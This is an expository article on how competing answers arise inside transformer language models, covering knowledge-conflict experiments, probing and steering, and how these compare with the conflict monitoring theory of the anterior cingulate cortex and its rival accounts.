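# Internal signals of competing answers and self-correction in large language models

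## How competing answers arise in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its factual answers can come from parametric knowledge, which training has left in the network's weights (the numbers that stay fixed while the model runs), or from contextual knowledge, which the prompt supplies. The two usually agree. When they support different answers, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The network can then contain support for both answers at once, although it outputs only one.

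Brains face a similar problem. According to the conflict monitoring theory in neuroscience, the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobe, measures how strongly incompatible responses compete and passes that measure to processes that adjust control. Whether anything in a language model does the same depends first on how two answers come to compete in the model.

Suppose a model's training text stated many thousands of times that Paris is the capital of France. A user pastes in a short passage saying the capital is Lyon, then asks for the capital. The model's weights raise the probability of Paris, while the passage raises the probability of Lyon. It isn't obvious which answer the model should give, because a good system would follow the passage if it corrected an outdated fact but ignore it if somebody had planted it to mislead the system.

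Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, created this situation experimentally. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 such prompts, and the models answered with either the real capital or the one stated in the prompt at least 80% of the time.

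### From the prompt to one printed word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the route from prompt to answer is much the same in each of them. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. The network then applies a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the stream:

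stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head gives a weight to every position up to the current one and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Earlier research that Yu and colleagues build on locates much of a model's factual knowledge in the MLP.

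In the France example, the layers at the word "France" can add information about the country, including its capital, and an attention head in a later layer can carry that information to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Another head can copy "Lyon" from the passage to the same position. Both contributions are added to the same vector. Addition doesn't force a choice between them, so the vector can support two incompatible answers at once.

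After the last layer the network compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to each logit and dividing by the total:

P(Lyon) = e^(logit of Lyon) / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Suppose Lyon has a logit of 14, Paris has 13, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Lyon then has a probability of about 73% and Paris about 27%. A sampling step picks one token. If it always picks the most likely token, every user gets Lyon, but if it draws at random according to the probabilities, about one user in four gets Paris. In both cases, users can't tell from the chosen word that the model had a second likely answer.

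Different contributions can also produce the same gap between the two logits. The final vector is a sum, so each logit is also a sum of contributions from the components below, apart from a last rescaling. One head might add 7 to Lyon's logit while another adds 6 to Paris's. Or a single head might add 1 to Lyon's logit while no other component affects either one. The gap is 1 in both cases, but only the first is a conflict in the sense used here, the simultaneous activation of incompatible answers.

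Separating such cases requires breaking the sum into its parts, which Yu and colleagues did for attention heads. For each head, they computed how much its output raised the logit of the in-context city relative to the memorised one. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open research model with 384 heads, some heads consistently pushed toward the memorised city and others toward the city in the prompt, so opposite pushes do feed the same final vector. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced the core result that attention heads contribute substantially to this competition. The heads' roles are not necessarily fixed, though. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, cite later work in which heads switched roles after small changes in the degree of conflict.

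Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models and also asked for the same facts with no misleading statement in the prompt. This check matters because a model that answers "Lyon" may never have learned "Paris", in which case there is no competition to study. In this check, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors. Capitals are a fairer test, since models with 1.4 billion parameters or more got at least 85% of them right without a misleading statement.

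They also looked at where in the network the two answers diverge. They used the logit lens, which applies the final scoring step to the output of every layer, as though the network stopped there. Across all the model families, the gap between the scores of the in-context and the memorised city became decisive only in the second half of the layers. The answers may still compete in the first half, because the lens detects only what is already in the format of the output, and earlier layers may hold either answer in some other form.

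Which answer a model gives depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, all 31 models shifted towards the in-context answer. With the same false statement in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital in 0% of cases when the prompt ended in a plain question and answer format, but favoured it in 95% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name.

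A model that never prints a stored answer under one phrasing may still have it in its weights. But a fact can be in the weights without contributing to a particular computation, and two answers conflict only if both contribute. Behaviour alone can't show whether the stored answer was active while the model printed the other one.

### What one token passes on to the next

When a language model processes a single token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 20 cannot affect layer 5 for that token. Information also moves only forward through the text, because attention at each position uses only that position and the ones before it.

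Earlier tokens still affect later ones in two ways. First, once the sampler has picked "Lyon", that token is added to the prompt, and every layer can use it in the next step. Second, software caches intermediate results from each layer's attention for all earlier positions, so the same layer can use them when it processes the next token.

The cache and the printed token carry different information forward. Cached activations from one layer are available at later positions to the same layer and, through the residual stream, to the layers above it. A late layer's result at one position can therefore reach the late layers at the next position through the cache, but it can reach the early layers only through the printed token. That token is the same whether the model gave "Lyon" a probability of 73% or 99.9%, so the closeness of the contest can affect later computation only if a trace of it survives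 in the cached activations or the model puts it into words.

If competing answers separate only in a transformer's later layers, a conflict monitor that depends on that separation has few layers left in which to change the current token. It could more easily influence the tokens that follow.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before the final answer, use the text route much more. For the France question, the model might write that the passage's answer is Lyon and the usual answer is Paris, then assess whether the passage is mistaken. Both candidates are then in the text as tokens, available to every layer at every later step. These models sometimes backtrack, meaning they abandon a step or answer they have already reached and take another.

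A model's written output is only partial evidence of how the model produced it, so researchers also study the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the activations, such as whether a passage contradicts a stored fact. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use ablation, in which they remove or zero a component and observe what changes. In steering, they alter the activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

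Yu and colleagues steered Pythia-1.4b by changing a single attention head that favoured the memorised capital. They multiplied the head's value vector, the information it passes on, by −0.7. In a small tuning set, this switched 86% of the memorised answers to the city in the prompt. Across all prompts, the share of in-context answers rose to 88% and the share of memorised answers fell to 4%. Because this head had been promoting the memorised answer (Warsaw), the answer in the prompt (London) was most likely already in second place. Making the model give the memorised answer was harder, and the method did not necessarily work on other tasks.

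### Why the question comes up in debates about consciousness

Knowledge conflicts matter for ordinary reliability. The debate over whether AI systems could be conscious gives a second reason for the comparison with conflict monitoring. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that people could do serious harm either by mistreating systems that matter morally or by caring for systems that don't. They ask AI companies to start assessing their systems for evidence of consciousness and robust agency.

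In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derive 14 "indicator properties" from the main neuroscientific theories of consciousness and from arguments about agency and embodiment. They consider a system with more of these properties a better candidate for consciousness. They distrust behavioural tests because developers can train a system to mimic people while it works in a quite different way. They point out that checking for some indicators may require looking at what the network has learned internally, which is why researchers are interested in activations.

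One of the 14 is agency, which means learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals. It counts for more when it involves "flexible responsiveness to competing goals". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Butlin and colleagues as holding that reinforcement learning (training by reward) is enough for the basic form, though with goals that come from outside the system.

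The clause about competing goals is a stronger requirement, and Butlin and colleagues give a specific reason for it. Food matters more to an animal when it is hungry, and shelter matters more when it is cold. To act sensibly, the animal has to bring together information about its different needs and compare how much each matters. Some philosophers and scientists have suggested that pleasant and unpleasant experience provides the common scale that makes these comparisons possible. If they are right, responsiveness to competing goals is relevant to consciousness in a way that pursuing a single goal is not.

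Conflict monitoring is plausibly part of how a system could meet the indicator, since a system that has to serve two goals would benefit from registering when they call for different actions, but this is a conjecture. Butlin and colleagues base their argument for the clause on the comparison of values, and a system could in principle compare values without a separate measure of conflict.

The Paris and Lyon case also differs clearly from the indicator. Paris and Lyon are competing answers under one goal, naming the capital of France, and correctness alone ranks them. The hungry animal with a predator near its food has two goals, eating and staying safe. Both are worth something to it, and no fact about the world makes one of them the wrong goal.

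Yu and colleagues describe their prompts as ambiguous between two tasks, recalling the known capital and accepting the new one. If a developer instructed the model to answer strictly from the passage and also to tell users nothing false, answering Lyon would follow the first instruction but answering Paris would follow the second. That conflict is closer to a competition between goals, but it would bear on the indicator only if experiments showed that the two instructions work as goals inside the network, with values that the network compares. The experiments on capitals don't attempt to show this. Evidence that a model represents two answers, or even that it detects their disagreement, therefore doesn't show that it meets the clause on competing goals.

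Some researchers reject the step from indicators to consciousness. Butlin and colleagues adopt computational functionalism as a working hypothesis, meaning they assume that carrying out the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, biological naturalism holds instead that consciousness needs a living, organic substrate. If so, no signal in a transformer's activations would be enough. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?*, a reply to the 2025 version of Butlin and colleagues' proposal, grants that functionalism allows for conscious AI in principle but doubts that anyone can judge that a specific system is conscious.

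Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a statistical model that estimates the probability of consciousness by combining a reader's confidence in various theories with the evidence from indicators. For current language models, the estimates ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the starting assumptions and on how one reads the evidence, and they warn against treating this as an established range. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether a network measures competition between answers and uses that measure, whichever theory of consciousness is right.

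## The conflict monitoring theory of the anterior cingulate cortex

Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, set out the conflict monitoring theory to explain what activates cognitive control, the ability to follow the current task when some other tendency is stronger. Existing theories described only what control does once it is active. They left control as "a sort of homunculus that 'just knows' when to intercede", a little person in the head who already has the ability the theories were supposed to explain.

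To remove the homunculus, a theory has to explain how the brain detects that it needs more control, sets the amount, and recognizes when to withdraw control as a task becomes automatic. People can't always know how much control they need before they start a task. In the Stroop task, described below, interference is larger on the first one or two trials of a block than on later ones, which suggests that people find out by attempting the task.

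According to Botvinick and colleagues, the brain runs many processes in parallel, and these interfere with one another where their pathways cross. Somebody who types from dictation while reading a different text aloud does both badly, because the heard words and the seen words each activate both speech and typing. One job of control is to prevent such clashes by favouring one pathway. A clash that occurs anyway probably means that control is too weak, so the brain can use it as a signal to strengthen control. In the theory, the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) only detects the clash, and other regions apply the control.

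### Two tasks that produce conflict

Much of the evidence comes from two laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. On an incongruent trial, the word and the ink differ, as when "red" appears in green ink and the correct response is "green". On a congruent trial they match, and on a neutral trial there is no colour word, only something such as a row of coloured Xs. People are slower on incongruent trials because reading is so practised that the word activates its own name even when they try to ignore it.

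In the flanker task, people see a row of five letters and respond only to the middle one, pressing one button for H and another for S. The row HHHHH is congruent, while SSHSS is incongruent because its outer letters, the flankers, are assigned to the wrong button. People respond more slowly and make more errors on incongruent rows. Psychologists call this effect of the irrelevant feature "interference" and usually measure it as the difference in response time between incongruent trials and either congruent or neutral ones.

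Both tasks resemble the ambiguous prompts about capitals, except that the instructions specify which feature is relevant, so control should favour the response to that feature.

### Conflict as energy

Botvinick and colleagues quantify conflict using connectionist models, small networks of units that excite and inhibit one another. Activity in one unit raises activity in another if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Units for incompatible responses have negative weights between them, so each suppresses the other.

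The measure is Hopfield energy, which John Hopfield had defined in 1982 for networks of this kind:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two response units, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and the sum counts each pair of units once. With two units and a weight of −1, the minus signs cancel and the energy is the product of their activations.

Suppose the unit for "green" has an activation of 0.8 and the unit for "red" has 0.1. The energy is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the activations are 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the energy is 0.30. The total activation is similar in the two cases (0.9 and 1.1), but the energy is almost four times as high in the second because both responses have substantial support. If either activation is zero, the energy is zero, however active the other response is.

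Energy meets the requirements that the psychologist Daniel Berlyne set out for a measure of conflict, although he used one based on entropy. Botvinick and colleagues chose energy because they could compute it directly from the activations in their models, and they don't claim that the brain calculates energy in particular. Several other measures would work, and a brain could obtain a similar one quite easily. If all the competing units excite a shared pool of inhibitory cells, the pool becomes more active when several units are active at once, and a monitor would only have to track the pool's activity.

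### Detecting conflict in three models

Brain imaging had already shown ACC activity in tasks where people override a habitual response, choose among several acceptable responses, or make errors. Botvinick and colleagues took an existing model of one task of each kind and added a unit whose activity equalled the energy among the competing responses. They kept the models' original parameters, so they couldn't tune the results to match the imaging data. However, they acknowledge that they chose models that shared their assumptions about parallel, interactive processing.

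The Stroop model has units for ink colours, words and responses, and two more for the tasks of colour naming and word reading. Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, a later reimplementation in software, gives the connections from words to responses a weight of 2.5 and those from colours 1.5. If both were equally active, the word would therefore determine the response. Activating the colour-naming unit adds enough support for the ink colour to determine it instead. In the theory, control is this kind of bias, which favours relevant information over a stronger tendency.

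When the model's input is the word "red" in green ink, the word activates one response and the ink colour activates the other. Energy was higher on these trials than on congruent or neutral ones, which matches the pattern of ACC activity in people. Weakening the colour-naming unit raised the peak energy further. This result matters more for the theory because it means that high conflict can indicate weak control.

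The next simulation models stem completion, in which a person sees the beginning of a word and supplies any word that fits, so there is no wrong answer to override. The model, originally built to explain reading, received either whole four-letter words or only their first two letters. A full word such as FISH caused a small, brief rise in energy as a few similar words became weakly active. The letters FI activated FISH, FIND, FINE, FIRE and others, which competed for much longer, and energy stayed high until one of them won.

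Botvinick and colleagues connect this with experiments on a similar task, in which people see a noun and produce a related verb. The ACC became less active after people had practised the same list several times, and active again when they received a new list. Barch and others in the group also predicted more activity when people produced a weakly related verb, such as "hear" for "bell", than a strongly related one, such as "ring", because the weaker verb has to overcome competition from the stronger one. Imaging data confirmed the prediction. This is better evidence than the simulation of stem completion, which reproduced a known finding.

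The third model performs the flanker task, with random noise added to every unit. Sometimes the noise helps the wrong response reach the threshold before the model has finished processing the letters. Processing continues after the response, so the correct response then becomes active while the incorrect one is still active. Over 500 simulated trials, energy was higher and lasted longer on errors than on correct responses, and on errors it peaked just after the response. The monitoring unit detects the overlap between the two responses without information about which is correct.

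### From conflict to control

In these three simulations the monitoring unit affected nothing else in the network. The second set of simulations connected it to control. After each trial, this rule set the strength of control for the next one:

C(t+1) = λC(t) + (1−λ)(αE(t) + β)

C(t) is the control signal on trial t, and E(t) is the conflict on that trial. The parameters α and β convert E(t) into the units of control, and λ, which lies between zero and one, determines how much of the old control signal carries over. Control changes slowly over many trials when λ is close to one, and depends almost entirely on the latest trial when λ is close to zero.

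For the flanker task, E is the energy summed over the trial, and C is the input to a unit that directs attention to the middle letter. The model limits C to between 0 and 3 and divides the remaining 3 − C equally between the left and right flankers. Botvinick and colleagues obtained their results with λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08.

Suppose that C is 1.5, so each side receives 0.75, and an incongruent trial produces an energy of 0.4 (both starting values are invented for illustration). The update is

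C(t+1) = 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (4.41 × 0.4 + 1.08) = 0.75 + 1.42 = 2.17

The middle letter now receives 2.17 and each side 0.41. If the next trial is congruent and its energy is 0.1, the same rule lowers C to about 1.85. Easy trials therefore reduce control, but not to its starting level.

The model produces conflict adaptation, the reduction in interference after an incongruent trial, because attention is tighter after such a trial and the flankers have less influence. It therefore predicts faster responses on incongruent trials, where the flankers are misleading, and slower responses on congruent trials, where they are helpful. Gratton, Coles and Donchin had found both effects in people in 1992.

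*The role of temporal predictability for early attentional adjustments after conflict* reports a more recent flanker experiment that gives an idea of the size of conflict adaptation. After a congruent trial, people took 376 milliseconds to respond on congruent trials and 478 on incongruent ones, an interference effect of 102 milliseconds. After an incongruent trial, the times were 395 and 470, so the effect fell to 75 milliseconds. Most of the change came from slower responses on congruent trials. Responses on incongruent trials became only 8 milliseconds faster, and people made more errors on them after an incongruent trial (18.9%) than after a congruent one (15.3%), whereas the theory predicts fewer. The difference in error rates between congruent and incongruent trials did shrink, so the experiment still counts as showing conflict adaptation in errors.

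*Variability, but Not Concentration, of Neuromelanin in the Substantia Nigra* also found less flanker interference after incongruent trials, so the behavioural effect is not in much doubt, but its cause is less certain. *The face of control* describes a confound that Mayr, Awh and Laurey identified in versions of the task with only two letters. When two congruent or two incongruent trials occur in a row, the display either repeats exactly or changes completely. When the trial type changes, as from HHSHH to SSSSS, some letters repeat and others change. People may respond faster to exact repetitions because they remember the last display and its response. That would speed up some of the trials on which the theory predicts faster responses, even with no change in control.

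The feedback rule can also explain why people show less Stroop interference when incongruent trials are common. C would settle at αE + β if every trial had the same energy, so in a mixed block it tracks the average conflict. With the invented flanker energies of 0.4 and 0.1, C would average about 1.85 with 25% incongruent trials and 2.51 with 75%. The gap would be smaller in the full model, because stronger control lowers the energy of later incongruent trials.

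Botvinick and colleagues tested this against Stroop data from Tzelgov, Henik and Berger, who had varied the proportion of incongruent trials from 12.5% to 37.5%. In both people and the model, interference fell as incongruent trials became more common, while the benefit of congruent words hardly changed. The simulation used λ = 0.95, so each trial supplied 5% of the new control signal and the adjustment built up gradually.

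People also tend to respond more slowly and more accurately for a few trials after an error. The model of this effect has a unit that partly activates both responses before the stimulus appears. Stronger early activation makes responses faster but less accurate. Botvinick and colleagues made α negative in this model, so conflict reduces the early activation and both responses need more evidence to reach the threshold. Errors usually involve high conflict, so the model slows down after them and returns to its usual speed over the following trials.

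According to this account, high conflict should slow the next response whether the current response is correct or an error. In the model, every trial shifts the balance between speed and accuracy a little. The psychologist Donald Laming had found that people's correct responses take similar amounts of time on trials that are close together, and the simulation reproduced this pattern.

The simulations show that one kind of feedback loop can produce all three effects, but the researchers had to choose separately for each task what control would act on. In the flanker model, control narrows attention, while in the model of slowing after errors, it makes responses more cautious. The monitor determines only the strength of the adjustment. Botvinick and colleagues assume that the task instructions determine its direction, though they leave open whether a richer signal could also carry information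 about which representations are in conflict.

### Testing the theory with brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer where neural activity has increased. Botvinick and his four co-authors on the 2001 paper, together with Douglas Noll, had used it in 1998 to test whether the ACC responds to errors as such. Participants saw letters one at a time and pressed a target key only when an X followed an A. Because 70% of trials were an A followed by an X, people came to expect the target after any A and to associate any X with the target key. Conflict therefore arose when a letter other than X followed an A, or when an X followed a letter other than A.

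ACC activity rose on both kinds of conflict trial even when people responded correctly. Botvinick and colleagues report that it also rose on errors, in exactly the same area. If the ACC detected only errors, its activity wouldn't have risen on correct trials.

In 1999, Botvinick and four others used the flanker task, with arrows in place of letters, to separate conflict from control. Many researchers believed that the ACC itself applies control, which would mean it should be most active when control is strong. The conflict monitoring theory predicts the opposite for incongruent trials. Control is relaxed after a congruent trial, so an incongruent trial that comes next should produce more conflict and more ACC activity than one that follows another incongruent trial.

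The results supported the conflict monitoring theory. One sentence in the 2001 paper reverses the finding and reports greater activity after an incongruent trial, but this must be a slip, because the same sentence describes control as weak in that condition, while the paper's prediction is that control is strong after an incongruent trial. Roelofs (2020), who argues against the theory, also describes the 1999 result in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* as less ACC activity on incongruent trials that followed incongruent ones.

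Carter, Macdonald and colleagues (2000), in *Parsing executive processes*, found a similar pattern using a different task and a different way of changing the level of control. They varied how often incongruent trials occurred in the Stroop task, and the ACC responded more when conflict was high and control was less engaged.

These experiments address whether the ACC detects conflict. They don't show that its activity causes the change in control, and Botvinick and colleagues described their evidence for that link as indirect. The ACC has extensive connections with the prefrontal cortex, which other research had implicated in control, and strong ACC activity tends to come just before people become more careful.

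*Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control* (Kerns, Cohen and colleagues, 2004) addressed the gap more directly. In a Stroop experiment that controlled for repetition effects, conflict-related activity in the ACC predicted later prefrontal activity and adjustments in behaviour. This is stronger evidence for the theory, but it is still a correlation, and some other process could drive both the ACC activity and the later adjustments. Botvinick and colleagues had suggested stronger tests. Damage to the ACC should reduce conflict adaptation, and electrical stimulation of its conflict-responsive cells should make behaviour more focused or cautious. The equivalent experiments in a language model are ablation and steering.

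### The brain's response to its own errors

Electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage, the error-related negativity (ERN), when people make mistakes in fast tasks. It begins around the time of the wrong response and peaks roughly 100 milliseconds later. The ACC is its most likely source.

The conflict monitoring theory attributes the error-related negativity (ERN) to conflict, which occurs when the correct and wrong responses are active at the same time. People often respond before they have finished processing the stimulus, and when processing catches up, the correct response becomes active alongside the wrong one. The theory requires less than another common explanation, which was that the brain compares the response it made with the one it intended. For that comparison, the brain would need to represent the correct response while making the wrong one, and it would need a separate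 process to compare the two.

Gehring and Fencsik recorded muscle activity in both hands during the flanker task. When people corrected an error, the wrong movement and the correcting movement typically overlapped, and the ERN coincided with the overlap. In another experiment, participants had to wait two seconds before responding, and their errors produced no ERN. Botvinick and colleagues argue that the competition between responses had probably ended by then.

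An obvious objection is that difficult incongruent trials also involve conflict when the person responds correctly, but researchers typically find no similar negativity after correct responses. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen answered this in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (2004) with simulations of the flanker task. In their model, conflict on correct trials occurs almost entirely before the response, because the correct response can reach its threshold only once it has largely overcome its competitor. On errors, most of the conflict occurs after the response. They therefore proposed that conflict on correct trials appears in the N2, another negative voltage that comes before the response, and that researchers had been looking for it too late. Their experiment confirmed the model's predictions about both signals.

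It seemed even harder to explain why Scheffers and Coles had found a larger ERN after errors on congruent trials than on incongruent ones, since incongruent trials are supposed to be the ones with conflict. The model also explains this by the timing of activation. If someone presses the S button in response to HHHHH, all five letters support the H response once processing catches up, so the H response becomes strongly active and competes with the error. After an error on SSHSS, only the middle letter supports the H response.

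Yeung and colleagues also showed that conflict after the response reliably indicated errors in the simulations. A system could therefore detect that it has probably made a mistake without a separate component that has the correct answer. This works only if processing continues after the response and produces support for a different answer. If a person doesn't know the right answer, or the stimulus disappears too soon, there may be no competing answer to create conflict.

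The theory doesn't account for everything the ACC does. A similar voltage appears when people get feedback that they were wrong, and pain also activates the region, although neither obviously involves competing responses. Botvinick and colleagues concluded that conflict is probably one of several signs of trouble that the ACC monitors. They consider it especially useful because it can arise before anything has gone wrong.

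### Five tests for conflict monitoring

The five tests that follow are an interpretation of the theory. Botvinick and colleagues wrote about brains and didn't list conditions that another kind of system would have to meet.

To pass the *competition* test, a signal must rise with support for incompatible responses, not with difficulty in general. Energy does this because it is a product of activations. Two responses with activations of 0.1 each give an energy of only 0.01, even though the system has little basis for choosing between them. The ACC data also count against difficulty as an explanation, because neither slowness nor inaccuracy explains why the ACC responds both on errors, which tend to be fast, and on correct trials with high conflict. In a language model, a signal that rose for every question about an obscure country would fail this test unless two answers were competing each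 time.

*Generality* means that the signal works across different contents and tasks. Botvinick and colleagues applied the same calculation to colour names, word stems and letters, and the theory would be much less appealing if each needed a separate monitor. A language model component that responded only to disagreements about capital cities would lack this generality. It is harder to say how general a signal must be. In their 2001 simulations, Botvinick and colleagues measured conflict only between responses or candidate words, and they left open whether the ACC also responds to conflict between stimuli or between tasks.

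The *reading* test requires that another process in the system takes the signal as input. This needs a separate test because a signal can be accurate without any other process using it. In the first set of simulations, the monitoring unit measured conflict accurately but had no influence on the network. In the second set, the control units received a signal based on the monitoring unit's activity. A probe trained on a language model's activations is like the monitoring unit in the first set, because it takes measurements from the model without influencing it.

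A system passes the *control* test if the process that receives the signal then changes the bias on processing. In the Stroop and flanker models, the process gives more weight to the relevant information. In the model of slowing after errors, it makes the system wait for more evidence, which is control in a looser sense. A language model would pass the reading test but fail the control test if it detected that a passage contradicted its stored knowledge and printed a warning, but kept weighing the two sources as before.

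For *persistence*, the change must outlast the conflict that caused it and reduce conflict later. Without this requirement, almost any network that settles on one answer could appear to qualify. The response units in the flanker model suppress each other, so one usually wins whether or not a monitor is present. The monitor's effect appears on the next incongruent trial, when the flankers have less influence and the two responses compete less. In a language model, such a change would have to persist in the cached activations or in the text.

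## Rival accounts of the anterior cingulate signal

The ACC is active in so many experiments that researchers disagree about what its activity measures. *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Vassena, Holroyd and Alexander, 2017) lists errors, conflict, reward, effort and pain among the proposals. Four alternatives to the 2001 conflict monitoring theory matter for language models because each would lead researchers to look for a different signal in the network.

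### The likelihood of an error

Joshua Brown and Todd Braver, who also co-wrote the 2001 paper, proposed in 2005 that the ACC learns which stimuli tend to lead to errors and becomes active when those stimuli reappear, whether or not two responses compete. On this account, incongruent trials activate the ACC because people often get them wrong.

If so, a stimulus feature that is associated with more errors but not more conflict should still raise ACC activity. Brown later found this effect, according to Vassena and colleagues. Another group failed to replicate the error likelihood effect. Brown and Braver attributed the failure to differences between participants, since the effect was larger in more risk-averse people.

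Yeung and Nieuwenhuis, in *Dissociating response conflict and error likelihood in anterior cingulate cortex*, separated the two explanations by response speed. In their simulations, fast responses involved little conflict but a high chance of error, while slow responses showed the opposite. They then measured the N2, a pre-response voltage that the conflict theory attributes to competition. It rose with conflict and fell as errors became more likely. This is good evidence against the error-likelihood explanation in fast tasks, provided that the N2 reflects ACC activity.

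A language model would have an analogous signal if training had given it an internal quantity that rises in contexts where it tends to be wrong. This quantity could be high for a question about an obscure country even if only one answer were active.

### Outcomes that fail to occur

The ACC responds more strongly to errors in situations where they are rare than in those where they are common, and Brown and Braver's error likelihood model couldn't reproduce this. In 2011 William Alexander and Brown proposed the predicted response-outcome (PRO) model, which explains the difference as an effect of surprise. In this model, the ACC predicts the likely results of an action and responds when a predicted result doesn't occur, whether that result would have been good or bad. An error on an easy task produces a large response because success was almost certain.

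The model also reproduces the ACC's response to conflict. One explanation is that an incongruent stimulus makes two responses likely, and one of them then doesn't happen.

The PRO model's more distinctive prediction is that when people expect to fail, a correct response should produce the kind of signal that usually follows an error. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* describes data that fit this prediction. When correct responses were unexpected, the negative voltage after them grew, while the error-related negativity shrank. However, the two voltages may come from different processes, in which case these data would not support the PRO model.

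*A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction* extends the PRO model to situations where people take no action, such as seeing something new or feeling pain. Competition between responses can't easily explain activity in these situations. But Botvinick and colleagues had already accepted that the ACC probably monitors several signs of trouble, so the PRO model's main advantage is that it needs only one calculation. Vassena and colleagues credit it with reproducing an unusually wide range of findings, though Alexander helped develop the model and co-wrote their review.

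A language model would have an analogue of the cingulate signal only if the network itself registered that the token it predicted had failed to appear, as when a passage makes "Paris" the likely next word but continues with "Lyon". Predicting the next token at every step isn't enough. Training software does compare each prediction with the actual token, but outside the network.

### The expected value of control

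Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, treat conflict as one input to a larger decision. Botvinick and Cohen also co-wrote the 2001 theory, which this account partly revises. In this account, the ACC estimates whether control is worth the effort, and uses the estimate to choose which task to favour and how strongly. Other regions, mainly the lateral prefrontal cortex, then carry out the choice.

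The quantity they define is

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

Here "signal" means a possible control setting, made up of a task and an intensity. "State" means the current situation, including the difficulty of the task and the person's motivation. For each setting, the formula multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability under that setting, adds these up, and subtracts the cost of that much control. The brain should choose the setting with the highest total.

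Suppose a correct answer on a Stroop trial earns 10 points and an error earns nothing (these figures are invented). Moderate control gives an 80% chance of success and the effort subtracts 1 point, so its expected value is 8 − 1 = 7. Strong control gives a 95% chance and the effort subtracts 2 points, so its expected value is 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, and the person should use strong control. If a correct answer earns only 4 points, the values are 2.2 for moderate control and 1.8 for strong control, so moderate control is better. The word and ink conflict equally in both cases, so the 2001 rule, which has no term for reward, would make the same adjustment in both.

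Experiments support the cost term. Shenhav and colleagues cite studies in which people avoided tasks that required more control, sometimes giving up reward to do so. Vassena and colleagues report that the ACC is more active when people prepare for an effortful task, even without conflict, errors or a choice. They also report that damage to the ACC impairs animals' decisions about whether a reward is worth the effort.

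They objected that the theory still lacked the computational detail needed to make falsifiable predictions. A quantity that combines rewards, costs, errors, conflict and pain can fit many results after the fact. For example, Kolling and colleagues linked ACC activity to the value of leaving a familiar place to search for food elsewhere, while Shenhav and colleagues attributed the same activity to how hard the choice was.

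To have an analogue of this signal, a language model would need to estimate how much a change in its processing would improve the expected result and weigh that against a cost. A reasoning model might do this when deciding whether to recheck an answer, but stopping early on easy questions wouldn't be enough to show that it had made such an estimate.

### Time on task

People respond more slowly on incongruent trials, so the ACC might simply be active for longer. This explanation is especially plausible for fMRI results because the fMRI signal builds up while neurons stay active.

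*A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* (Beldzik and Ullsperger, 2024) describes how Grinband and colleagues tested the idea by selecting trials according to response time. When congruent and incongruent trials had equal response times, ACC activity was also equal. When they chose slower congruent trials and faster incongruent ones, ACC activity was higher on the congruent trials, the reverse of the usual difference.

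However, conflict itself slows responses. On a slow congruent trial, random noise might have partly activated the wrong response, so matching trials by speed could also match them by conflict. Defenders of the conflict theory argued that conflict follows response time more closely than it follows trial type.

Weissman and Carp (2013), in *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex*, answered this with a task that had only one response. Twenty-four adults pressed a button whenever a pentagon appeared. No other response could compete, yet activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex, the area around the ACC, rose with response time. The increase was large enough to explain the whole difference between congruent and incongruent trials in a separate task with three buttons.

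That is a serious problem for the conflict explanation of the fMRI data, but the calculation extrapolates from one task to another. Responses to the pentagon averaged 376 milliseconds, while those in the three-button task averaged 661 on congruent trials and 858 on incongruent ones. The relation between response time and brain activity may differ between the two tasks.

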